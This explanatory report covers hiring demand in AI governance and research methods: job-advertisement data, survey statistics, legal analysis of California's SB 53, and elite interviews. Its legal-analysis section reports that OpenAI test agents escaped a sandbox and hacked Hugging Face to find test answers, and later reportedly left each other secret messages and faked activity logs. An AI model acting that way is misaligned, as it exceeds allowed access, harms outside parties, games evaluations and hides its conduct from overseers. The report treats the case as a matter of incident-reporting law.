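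Both sides can be right, because an employer may have many suitable applicants but be unable to identify them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a post and the employer wants someone from the best 1%, or ten people. Selection tests predict performance only moderately well. If test scores and performance have a correlation of 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, the top scorer has only about a one-in-five chance of being among the ten. The employer may hire someone who disappoints or hire nobody, and will then report that good people are hard to find, even though at least nine suitable applicants were rejected.

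This helps to explain why employers rely so much on colleagues' recommendations, which favour people who already have contacts in the field. Some people who help mid-career professionals change jobs think that employers also overvalue experience inside the effective altruism movement. They say a candidate with a couple of years at the movement's organisations can beat one who has held much more responsible posts elsewhere. Their evidence comes from conversations with people trying to move, who may not know why they were turned down. But if they are right, employers that complain about a lack of senior staff are rejecting some of the people they need.

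Applicants have suggested ways to hire with less effort. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* asks why employers don't start with a shortlist from a shared database of candidates, and suggests this might fill 80% of jobs faster with decent people. Another applicant proposed closing each round after about 70 applications, arguing that the best person in a much larger group would hardly be better. The example above gives a rough idea of how much worse the hire would be. The top scorer among 1,000 applicants would on average perform at about the 95th percentile, compared with about the 89th for the top scorer among 100. An employer might accept that loss to fill a routine post faster, but probably not when hiring a research director.

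Much of the disagreement comes from appeals that don't specify who is needed. One forum reader compared them to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city but runs out after serving 50 people, so the other customers have wasted a journey and may not come back. One employer wrote that there were tens or even hundreds of people they would gladly hire as researchers, but that people who could develop a research strategy and carry it out unaided were much harder to find. An appeal for "more talent" will bring in more of the researchers who are already easier to find.

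## What job advertisements ask for

Employers commit more when they advertise a job than when they complain to a researcher in an interview, because they usually have money for the post and will have to read the applications. There are also thousands of advertisements, while the interview studies covered a few dozen employers at most. But researchers have to turn the advertisements into data to find out which skills employers want, and their method affects the results.

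### How advertisements become data

A study of job advertisements starts with collecting them. 80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on pressing global problems. Its staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, take suggestions from experts and readers, and pick the jobs they find most promising. They normally spend less than a minute on a job if they already know the employer and the type of work. Lightcast, a labour market analysis company, uses software to gather advertisements from more than 65,000 websites and removes the duplicates. The 80,000 Hours board is a small selection that reflects its staff's opinions about which jobs matter, while Lightcast's collection includes almost any kind of employer that advertises online.

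Each advertisement is then labelled. 80,000 Hours gives a job one or a few broad tags, such as "research" or "policy". Lightcast matches advertisements to a long list of skills, which researchers can search by keyword. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) used a slower method: people read each advertisement and marked the passages about duties, education, knowledge and skills. Reading picks up details that tags miss, but four million advertisements are too many to read, and old ones are hard to find.

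Researchers can then count how often each label appears and how often two labels appear on the same job. The second count, called co-occurrence, shows which skills employers want in one person.

### AI safety jobs on one board

The fieldbuilder who reviewed the public evidence on hiring in April 2026 had recently analysed 3,654 postings for AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours board. The postings dated from March 2023 to March 2026 and came from 540 organisations. "Research" was the most common tag, on 43% of postings, followed by "policy" on 24.4% and "software engineering" on 20.7%. "Outreach" appeared on 6.9% and "legal" on only 1.2%.

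Most of these jobs are not in governance. The policy tag is the nearest thing to a count of governance jobs, but it misses people such as an operations manager at a policy institute. How often it appears depends heavily on the employer:

| Employer | Postings | Tagged "policy" | Tagged "research" |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | 215 | 39% | 54% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 75% | 40% |
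| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 30% | 47% |
| Universities | 229 | 22% | 86% |
| AI companies | 645 | 14% | 37% |
| All postings | 3,654 | 24% | 43% |

Across public institutions, 54.9% of postings had the policy tag, but more than half of all the postings came from the AI Security Institute, which needs many engineers to test models. A third of its postings had the software engineering tag, compared with 12% at other public bodies. The combined figure therefore understates the share of policy jobs at most of these employers.

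More than half of the postings don't appear in the table's separate rows, because the fieldbuilder classified only employers whose type was fairly clear and left out many small companies.

Among non-governmental organisations, 21% of postings had the outreach tag, so research tags outnumbered outreach tags by a little over two to one. This ratio is lower than Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates, but the two ratios are hard to compare because a job can have both tags and the outreach tag includes general communications work.

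Leadership jobs looked very different. Of 349 postings with titles such as "Director", "Head" or "Chief", 52.4% had the management tag, about a third had the policy tag, and only 8.6% had the research tag. The fieldbuilder, who had expected more demand for research backgrounds, concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong approach. But a search for these titles also finds heads of operations and finance, who don't need to do research. And a director of a research institute may need to judge research well even if management is the main skill.

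80,000 Hours' own choices also affect the figures. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024. The rise coincided with 80,000 Hours' decision to rank AI governance and policy as its top career path. Employers were probably advertising more policy jobs, but 80,000 Hours also had a new reason to look for them.

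### Whether the field needs lawyers

Only 44 of the 3,654 postings had the legal tag, about 15 a year. Of these, 27 (61%) also had the policy tag, compared with 24.4% of all postings. Employers who advertise for legal skills are therefore about two and a half times as likely as the average employer on the board to want policy skills too. The research tag appeared on 25 of the 44, and 19 had all three tags.

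The same 27 postings are only 3% of the 890 with the policy tag. A lawyer looking at these jobs would benefit from learning about policy, but a policy analyst would rarely see a job that also has the legal tag.

The fieldbuilder concluded that legal skills were not in very high demand and that the field probably didn't need to attract people from law. This conclusion is reasonable if it means that few organisations on the job board want a full-time lawyer, but much weaker if it means that few need legal knowledge.

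One reason is that 80,000 Hours tags only the most important skills. The 3,654 postings have about 6,000 tags between them, or 1.6 each. If a think tank wants an analyst who can work out what the EU's AI Act requires, the job may well get only the tags "policy" and "research". If one in ten of the policy postings without a legal tag involved substantial legal work, that would add 86 postings to the 44 and roughly triple the total. Nobody has checked the true share. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the fieldbuilder's later review, mentions that some government posts require a law or policy degree, but a posting with that requirement might not get a legal tag.

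The board also misses some places where lawyers would work. 80,000 Hours says it is less able to find and check vacancies in languages other than English, and that jobs outside the United States and Britain may be underrepresented. Much of the work of applying the AI Act happens in those countries. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they are keen to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise such jobs publicly. An institute that wants a veteran technology lawyer might approach one directly.

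Other data show that some legal employers do care about these subjects. Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched AI-related advertisements for terms such as "responsible AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety". In the United States, these terms appeared in 3.5% of AI-related advertisements for legal occupations in the year to March 2025, the highest share of any occupation, compared with about 1% of all AI-related advertisements. Because these are shares of each occupation's AI-related advertisements, the number of such legal jobs may still be small.

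Even if demand for lawyers is higher than the tags suggest, the field may not need to train all of them, since employers can usually find lawyers outside the field for internal work such as contracts. Drafting a workable rule for advanced AI models takes different skills, but the legal tag covers both kinds of work.

### What commercial employers want

*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (2025), by Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues from Purdue University and CSET, is the largest study of advertisements in this area and is mostly about ordinary companies. The researchers searched Lightcast's American data for 2018 to 2023 for 72 AI-related skills and found 4,457,851 advertisements. They then developed 30 keywords about ethics and 58 about governance, with help from GPT-4, earlier research and expert review. Searching the AI advertisements for these keywords yielded 388,107 ethics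 postings and 367,439 governance postings, with 114,913 containing both kinds of term.

To find the skills that set these jobs apart, they calculated a location quotient, a measure that economists normally use to see whether an industry is concentrated in one region:

LQ = (k/n) ÷ (P/N)

Here n is the number of governance postings, k is how many of them ask for a given skill, N is the number of postings of all kinds, and P is how many of those ask for the skill. If 20% of governance postings and 5% of all postings asked for project management, the quotient (k/n)/(P/N) would be 4. A figure above 1 means the skill is more common in governance postings than in postings overall. The comparison group was about 39 million postings from 2023.

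The most distinctive skill groups for governance jobs included risk management, legal compliance, financial regulation, policy analysis, project management and managing people. Advertisements for ethics jobs listed more science and technology skills, including cybersecurity and medical research, but also shared several skills with governance jobs, such as risk management and legal compliance.

Some of these results follow from the method. The researchers associated terms such as "compliance", "risk management" and "policy development" with governance when building their keyword list. If a job counts as governance because it mentions risk management, risk management will be common in governance jobs. The demand for project management and people management is more informative, because those skills are less obviously part of the definition. The final keyword list is confidential, so outsiders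 can't check how large this effect is.

The definition of governance is also very broad. The AI-related terms included some connected with automation and DevOps, a way of building and running software, so an advertisement for a software engineer who must also know about compliance could count as an AI governance job. Environmental regulation appears among the distinctive governance skills, which suggests that many of these jobs have little to do with governing AI. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate specialists from people who do a little governance work as part of their job. Their estimate of more than 100,000 postings a year is best read as the number of AI-related jobs that involve some ethics, compliance or risk work.

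The trend is a little more reliable, because the definition stayed the same throughout. Postings that asked for ethics and governance skills rose from around 6% of AI postings in 2018 to around 10% in 2023. They also held up better than other AI jobs in 2023, when AI postings fell almost to their 2018 level. Demand was highest in finance and insurance, where governance postings rose from 0.53% of all advertisements in 2018 to 1.04% in 2022, then fell to 0.83%.

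Companies often add AI duties to existing jobs. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analysed 1,143 American advertisements for privacy jobs and found AI-related language in 51% of them. This language was spread across legal, compliance and governance work rather than concentrated in a separate occupation. This fits the IAPP's finding that nearly all organisations wanted more people for AI governance but few were recruiting specialists.

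Commercial employers thus seem to want people who can manage projects and keep a company within the law, while the non-profits on the 80,000 Hours board more often want research, policy or outreach skills. But the difference in demand for legal knowledge arises partly because the two sources label skills differently. Lightcast can record many skills from one advertisement, while 80,000 Hours picks only the main ones. Given the same advertisement for a bank's AI risk manager, Lightcast might record legal compliance while 80,000 Hours might tag the job "management".

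Wiese and colleagues also point to skills the work may require but advertisements are unlikely to mention, such as moral philosophy, sociology and an understanding of how technology and society affect each other. They include bravery, since an ethicist may have to recommend something that costs the employer money. Companies may leave these skills out because they expect universities to teach them or don't know they need them. A university that designed a course entirely from advertisements would leave them out too.

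### Methods hidden inside "research"

The research tag appears on 1,571 postings, but it doesn't show whether the employer wanted someone to run experiments on models, design an opinion poll or interview officials. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that writing about hiring often leaves "research" undefined. The word usually seems to mean technical research but sometimes includes legal and policy work. The 414 postings tagged both research and policy are probably closer to governance research, but the tags don't show which methods the jobs involve.

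Even the full advertisement may not show which research methods a job requires. GovAI describes its Research Fellow job, now closed to applications, by topics such as risk management and the economics of AI, and by products such as policy memos and academic papers. It asks for a record of useful research but names no method. Yet in 2025 GovAI researchers surveyed experts about safety thresholds for advanced AI and ran a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work. A count of the methods named in GovAI's job descriptions would miss its need for people who can run surveys and experiments.

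An employer has good reasons to leave required methods out of an advertisement. Listing them could put off an excellent applicant who would learn a new one in a few months, and the institute may not know which questions it will be studying a year later. If an advertisement doesn't mention "survey design", that is therefore very weak evidence that nobody wants the skill.

### Demand is not shortage

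Advertisements measure only demand, so a skill that many of them ask for may still be easy to find. If 100 research jobs attract 500 suitable applicants and ten legal jobs attract four, research will be the far more common tag, but only legal jobs will go unfilled. Research is the most common tag on the board, but the jobs GovAI lists as most in demand are in operations, communications, research management, programme management and policy engagement.

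An increase in job advertisements doesn't prove a shortage of suitable people. 80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, but it had also become better at finding them. To tell whether there is a shortage, we need to know how many suitable people apply, how long jobs stay open and whether pay is rising.

The available figures on applicants are mainly for fellowships. GovAI's *Talent Systems Specialist*, an advertisement from late 2024, said that applications for each group of fellows had grown from 300 to 1,500 in a year. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. It hosted 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, so there were roughly 220 applications per place. That was down from about 270 in 2024, because places grew faster than applications. These ratios are approximate, since people often apply the year before they start.

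The totals are also a poor guide to how many applicants were suitable. The same advertisement mentioned a rapid increase in AI-assisted applications, which take less effort to send. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that many openings for generalists draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

Those expectations can be very high. In *Hiring Manager*, an advertisement from August 2025, GovAI told candidates that the difference between hiring someone at the 95th percentile and someone at the 99th compounds across everything the institute does. It also said it had too little capacity to assess applicants, which adds to the difficulty described earlier of identifying the best candidates.

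Data on how long jobs take to fill is harder to find. Lightcast removes duplicate advertisements, so a job that an employer advertises repeatedly may look like a single vacancy. On the 80,000 Hours board, one job may appear several times, or one advertisement may cover several jobs. The fieldbuilder thought neither problem was likely to change the totals much, but both make it hard to tell which jobs employers failed to fill.

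In August 2025, GovAI advertised for a *Hiring Specialist* in London at £66,000 to £80,000. By 2026, it was offering £74,000 to £91,000 for a job with the same title, about 13% more at the midpoint. GovAI had also made experience with hiring databases essential rather than optional, so the higher pay may not be only a response to scarcity. One operations job also isn't representative of policy researchers' pay.

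On the commercial side, IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) gives an average base salary of $190,000 for people in legal and compliance jobs in AI governance. Median pay was $151,800 for people who worked only in AI governance and $123,000 for those who worked only in privacy. The gap may reflect a shortage of AI governance specialists, or they may be more senior or work in richer industries. More than 1,600 people answered the survey, but it was the first in the series to include AI governance salaries, so it can't show whether they are rising faster than pay in comparable jobs.

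## Survey research, legal analysis and elite interviews

In *How social science research can inform AI governance*, a talk from early in the Covid pandemic, the political scientist Baobao Zhang named survey research, legal analysis and elite interviews as skills GovAI had come to value. When an audience member asked whether the field was short of money or people, Zhang replied that GovAI had the funding and needed people to do the research, including someone to help with surveys. That was one employer's position about six years ago. Published studies have to explain their methods, which job advertisements rarely name, so the studies are better evidence of what each method demands and of how much of the work an institute can pay someone else to do.

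### Surveys

Researchers planning a survey first choose the population, the people they want to draw conclusions about. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe wanted to know what American adults thought of AI, and had the polling company YouGov interview 2,387 people in the summer of 2018.

Pollsters ideally draw people at random, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, but YouGov uses a panel of volunteers. It matched respondents by gender, age, race and education to a list of target people drawn from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. This reduced the 2,387 interviews to a final sample of 2,000. The sample resembled the country in those four respects but could differ in others. For example, people who join an online panel probably spend more time online than average, which matters in a poll about technology.

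Wording can mislead even when the sample is good. Zhang and Dafoe report that in 2018 an overwhelming majority of Americans thought AI and robots should be carefully managed. Few people would favour careless management, so the question offered little real choice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,320 adults in June and July, asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 68% said too little while 8% said too much. The two results can't show how opinion changed between 2018 and 2026, because someone may want companies to manage AI carefully and still think the government has done enough. Measuring change requires repeating the same question, as Annenberg did. In February and March, 65% had said too little.

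Many people have no opinion about AI policy, and researchers must decide how to count them. In Annenberg's earlier poll, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and 33% weren't sure. Leaving out the unsure would raise the 52% to 78%. Other respondents give an opinion they have only just formed. To detect this, an audience member at Zhang's talk suggested adding a made-up governance problem to the list and seeing how many people called it important. Zhang and Dafoe hadn't done this, but it would have been useful because their respondents had rated all 13 real problems as important.

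Even a matched sample won't have exactly the right mix of people, so pollsters weight the answers. If 40% of respondents but only 30% of adults have a degree, each graduate counts as 0.75 of a person and everyone else as about 1.17. Zhang and Dafoe used weights based on age, gender, race, education, region and vote in the 2016 election.

Weighting corrects the mix but costs some precision. For a random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

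margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.98 / √n

With 2,000 people, this comes to 2.2 percentage points. Unequal weights make the result depend more heavily on some respondents, so the true margin is larger. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, and multiply the margin by its square root. Annenberg's 1,320 respondents would give a margin of 2.7 points by the simple formula, but the design effect of 1.67 raises it to 3.5 points, the same as for a random sample of 790 people. With the same design effect, Zhang and Dafoe's margin would be 2.8 points.

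Some pollsters don't adjust the margin of error for weighting. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a weighted poll of 2,000 adults, reports a margin of 2.2 points, the same as the simple formula gives without that adjustment. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), which polled the same number of people, reports 2.6 points.

| Poll | People | Margin by the simple formula | Published margin | Design effect |
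|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 (implied) |
| YouGov, 2023 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 (implied) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.67 |

The margin of error affects which findings are worth reporting. The rise from 65% to 68% in Annenberg's polls could easily be chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, a change much too large to be chance.

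The margin of error is larger for a small group within a sample than for the whole sample, and a common mistake is to use the whole-sample margin for both. Zhang said that people with computer science or engineering degrees rated every governance problem as less important than others did. The sample included 195 of these graduates, so the margin for a percentage among them is at least 7 points. Each respondent saw only five of the 13 problems, which leaves about 75 of these graduates per problem and a margin of over 11 points. The pattern across all 13 problems is therefore more convincing than the result for any one of them.

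Researchers can also build an experiment into a survey by randomly giving respondents different wording or information and comparing their answers. Zhang has used this method to study workers who underestimate the chance that machines will take over their jobs. Correcting their beliefs did not make them more supportive of redistribution. Survey experiments need large samples. With 2,000 people split into two equal groups, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is 4.4 points, twice the margin for the whole sample. Researchers may also be tempted to try many comparisons and report the one that worked. Zhang and Dafoe guarded against this by publicly registering their analysis plan in advance.

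Surveys of experts raise different problems. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and elsewhere to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Fifty-one replied, and 98% agreed that outsiders should audit the companies' models. The margin of about 14 points that the formula gives for 51 people has no clear meaning here, because the formula assumes a random draw from a larger population. Schuett and colleagues picked people they considered leading experts, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured those they knew.

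Most of the 92 people on the list supported outside audits, whatever the 41 who did not reply thought. Of the 51 who replied, 50 (98%) agreed with outside audits. If all 41 others had disagreed, support among the 92 would have been 54%, and if they had all agreed, it would have been 99%. How well the list represents experts in general is a matter of judgement.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that agreement was high partly because the statements were abstract. Someone can favour outside audits in principle and still oppose every specific proposal about who should do them. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to the statement on "enterprise risk management", and the researchers admitted that they should have explained the term better.

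They also reported that company staff agreed with the statements significantly more than academics did. But the test seems to have treated every rating as coming from a different person. With 25 company staff and 13 academics, their test statistic can't exceed 325, but they report about 325,000. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks. Zhang and Dafoe used a standard correction for repeated answers from the same respondent.

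Catching errors like these takes training. When Zhang ran the 2018 survey, she was a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale, and Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford. They credit two research assistants and two YouGov staff members. Political science, sociology and psychology departments commonly teach survey methods. A few months' study is probably enough to write and test a short questionnaire, but sampling, weighting and experiments usually take graduate work. An institute with money can buy the sampling and weighting from a polling company, but it still needs someone who knows which questions are worth asking and what can't be concluded from the answers. A newcomer can start with *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), an overview of existing surveys from the Centre for the Governance of AI, written partly for people planning new ones.

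### Legal analysis

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The question of whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident illustrates how legal analysis works.

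The analyst first finds the text of the law, because summaries are unreliable. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) lists cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI among the things companies must report, which seems to cover the attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the duty as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise, which seems to exclude it. Both get the definition wrong, since the first omits most of its conditions and the second omits a whole category of incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the full text but marks it as an unofficial copy, so a careful lawyer would also check the official version and look for later amendments.

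The next step is to interpret the text, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, which on the natural reading means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage |
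| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The analyst then applies these words to the facts. One of the models was unreleased, but this doesn't matter because the act defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply, and all of its conditions must be met.

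Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through these conditions for LawAI within weeks of the attack. They thought the exception for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability inside the sandbox, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company. They were less sure about deception, because the agents might just have used every available means to finish the task, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

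In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faked logs greatly strengthen the case for deception. But on 10 August a state official had already told a legislative hearing that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

The condition about catastrophic risk remains the hardest. One could argue that models able to exploit an unknown software flaw and break into a company unasked might next cause a billion dollars of damage. Arnold and Llerena thought the link between this attack and harm on that scale was weak, and noted that almost any improvement in capability makes a model potentially more dangerous. The act doesn't specify how large an increase is "material" or what to compare it with. The agency's website doesn't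 seem to settle this either. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center invites developers to submit reports confidentially and refers them to the text of the bill.

The act also doesn't make clear when the 15 days start. They run from discovering "the critical safety incident", which could mean discovering the event or discovering the facts that make it reportable. For example, a developer might learn of a break-in and find out weeks later that the model had faked its logs.

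After applying the law, the analyst can look for gaps in it and ask whether legislators left them on purpose. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 explains that the bill was narrowed to meet objections. Amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and tightened definitions. A court might see this history as a reason not to extend the reporting duty to new cases. The same gap exists in New York and Illinois, which use an identical definition.

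Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive or more dangerous than before, when reporting is meant to start that investigation. They want companies to report unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. Many others now want companies to have to report more. OpenAI itself called for amendments in August, according to Chen's (2026) Engadget article, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that companies report more kinds of incident, and do so within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

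Turning such a recommendation into a rule is hard. Suppose a drafter writes that developers must report any event in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer. That rule clearly covers the Hugging Face attack, and nobody has to decide whether the agents were deceptive. But it also covers every case in which a criminal uses a released model to break into a website, which could mean thousands of reports. Limiting the rule to acts that no person requested would remove those cases, but it might also exclude the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, though only inside the sandbox. The drafter would have to define what counts as a request, then test the new wording on more cases.

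A wider duty also means more reports to read. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident information. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

Another common mistake is to check only one statute. Conduct that is not reportable under SB 53 may still break other laws. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. Analysts can also mistake an official's duty for a citizen's right. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found that North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people affected by their AI systems. The same document says that it creates no enforceable right, so someone who never gets a notice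 can't use it to demand one.

Law schools teach this kind of reading. An American law degree takes three years, usually after a first degree in another subject, and most new lawyers need some years of practice before they can draft a rule that will withstand challenges from a determined opponent. An institute with money can hire such a lawyer or pay a law firm, but lawyers who also know how AI companies test their models are harder to find. A lawyer without that knowledge would struggle to judge whether a test of hacking skill was "designed to elicit" an escape.

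### Elite interviews

Researchers interview people with power or inside knowledge to learn things that can't be learned from polls and statutes, such as why officials dropped a proposal or what AI researchers expect their employers to do next.

Researchers who interview elites first have to decide whom to approach. To understand how North Carolina wrote its AI plan, Gaikwad and colleagues used public records to choose nine members of the council that advised on it, covering all four subcommittees. They interviewed five before the state released the plan in July 2026 and four afterwards, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Different people took part in each round, so the interviews can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

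*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) examines what leading researchers think about AI systems that do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. With no membership list to work from, the team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed, about one in seven. Seven of the 25 had written relevant papers, eight came through conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts made through the MATS fellowship. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies and four more had previously done so.

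Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. This is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because people who have written about the subject or know someone at MATS are more likely than most to take it seriously. Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which widened the range of views but didn't make the sample representative.

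The interviews are more useful for explaining why people disagree. Researchers at AI companies said their managers encouraged discussion of the subject, while academics said it was risky to raise, and one thought it could make a person look like a crackpot. A survey with fixed answers could have measured the difference between the two groups but would probably have missed this explanation.

Getting an interview often depends on who is asking. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) draws on 20 hours of interviews with American government employees and companies that sell AI to the government. The researchers found that introductions through shared connections helped both groups feel comfortable speaking openly. But people recruited through an acquaintance may share that acquaintance's outlook.

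Most elite interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. Field and colleagues asked about the path to automated research, then about how companies might respond, and finally about risks and rules. They defined terms such as "intelligence explosion" on first use, so that people wouldn't disagree merely because they understood the words differently. They often asked what evidence would change a person's mind. Because busy people may cut an interview short, the guide in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) marks five of its questions as priorities. It also includes an instruction for interviewers to write down their observations immediately afterwards.

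Officials and company staff may speak frankly only if nobody can trace their words to them. In the study by Gaikwad and colleagues, there were nine participants and the council's membership was public, so a remark about one subcommittee's work could identify the speaker even without a name. The researchers therefore left out people's roles and subcommittees, and they removed even the pseudonym from the most specific remarks so that readers couldn't link several quotations to one person. Field and colleagues let participants review their own quotations before publication. These protections help win participants' trust, but when speakers are anonymous, readers can't tell whether they had a reason to distort the truth.

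Researchers therefore need to check what people tell them. One council member had expected little action from the legislature. Gaikwad and colleagues looked up the state's bill records and found that two bills with enforcement powers had not moved since 2025. Members also said that agencies lacked the staff to do everything in the plan, and according to the plan, the state will have to redirect existing funding. The documents support these accounts, although they can't prove that a lack of staff was the reason for a particular omission. But without the interviews, the researchers might not have thought to look in the documents for signs of limited capacity.

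The last step is coding, in which researchers label passages by theme so that they can compare interviews. Two people may label the same passage differently, so careful teams measure how often they agree. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On this measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Gaikwad and colleagues report 0.81, which researchers usually consider high. In the study by Field and colleagues, one person developed all the themes, so there was no second opinion to compare.

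Their results show how much the coding of answers can affect a reader's impression. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable systems for internal use. A chart in the same paper covers the 20 people who gave a clear answer to a similar question. It classes only 10 of them as expecting companies to keep such models internal, and six as giving mixed answers. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of this view.

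Coding interviews well takes a long time. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), a study of regulators who investigate manipulative website design, two researchers coded the interviews separately and met after every three to compare their work. Each meeting took two to three hours. One researcher had focused on the software tools and the other on the regulators' daily work, and they had to reconcile the two approaches before coding all the interviews again.

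Political science and sociology departments teach interviewing and coding, usually to graduate students, and a capable student can probably learn the basics in a term. It takes longer to learn a subject well enough to notice an evasive answer, or to build a reputation that makes officials willing to reply. An institute can't buy that reputation as easily as it can buy a poll. The quickest way to get it is probably to hire a former official, but employers already struggle to find people with that kind of experience.

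### What AI tools do for each method

With AI, researchers can interview as many people as a poll does. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), a chatbot held semi-structured interviews with 1,058 US residents about AI's effects on the economy. A public-opinion expert designed the questions, and a language model helped extract quotations and group them into themes. Each participant received $16 for a session of about an hour, which comes to roughly $17,000 in total. One person working 40 hours a week would need about six months to hold that many sessions. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) tests similar interviewers in German, by text and by voice.

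These tools don't solve the problem of sampling. The 1,058 participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and recruiting more people from the same site wouldn't make the sample more representative. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes AI agents that discuss policy using interview transcripts. The agents might produce arguments that a survey designer overlooked, but their conclusions are not evidence of what the public thinks.

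A chatbot that can interview paid volunteers on Prolific, who risk little by talking about the economy, may still fail with officials. An official who describes a dispute inside a ministry is risking their career, and will probably want to know and trust the interviewer.

Trust also limits what researchers can do with the recordings. Field and colleagues used software to transcribe their interviews and gave anonymised transcripts to Claude, which sorted participants' views into categories. Gaikwad and colleagues used AI models only on public documents, not on their transcripts. Researchers who plan to use AI on transcripts should tell participants beforehand, and some participants may then refuse to take part.

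AI is already good at finding and sorting legal and policy texts. Gaikwad and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 49 AI governance documents from 19 states in a single day. When two researchers checked a random sample, they agreed with the model on 97 of 100 decisions. The kappa was only 0.81, which implies that they would have agreed on about 84 by chance, probably because most labels applied to most documents. The check was therefore less demanding than it looks, but the model still did well, and newer models would probably do better.

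The researchers still decided for themselves which provisions were legally binding and read the most important documents in full. A label such as "incident reporting" is correct for SB 53 but doesn't show that the duty may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Researchers have also used hand-coding to test automated methods. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) compares topics software found in EU policy documents with themes people identified in some of the same texts.

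For *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), researchers interviewed 24 specialists about a tool that scores AI policies. Policy analysts asked for a feature linking each score to the provisions behind it, so that they could compare similar clauses in different laws. The specialists found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise. This is a problem because the weights determine, for example, how much transparency counts relative to enforcement, and people with different priorities will want different weights.

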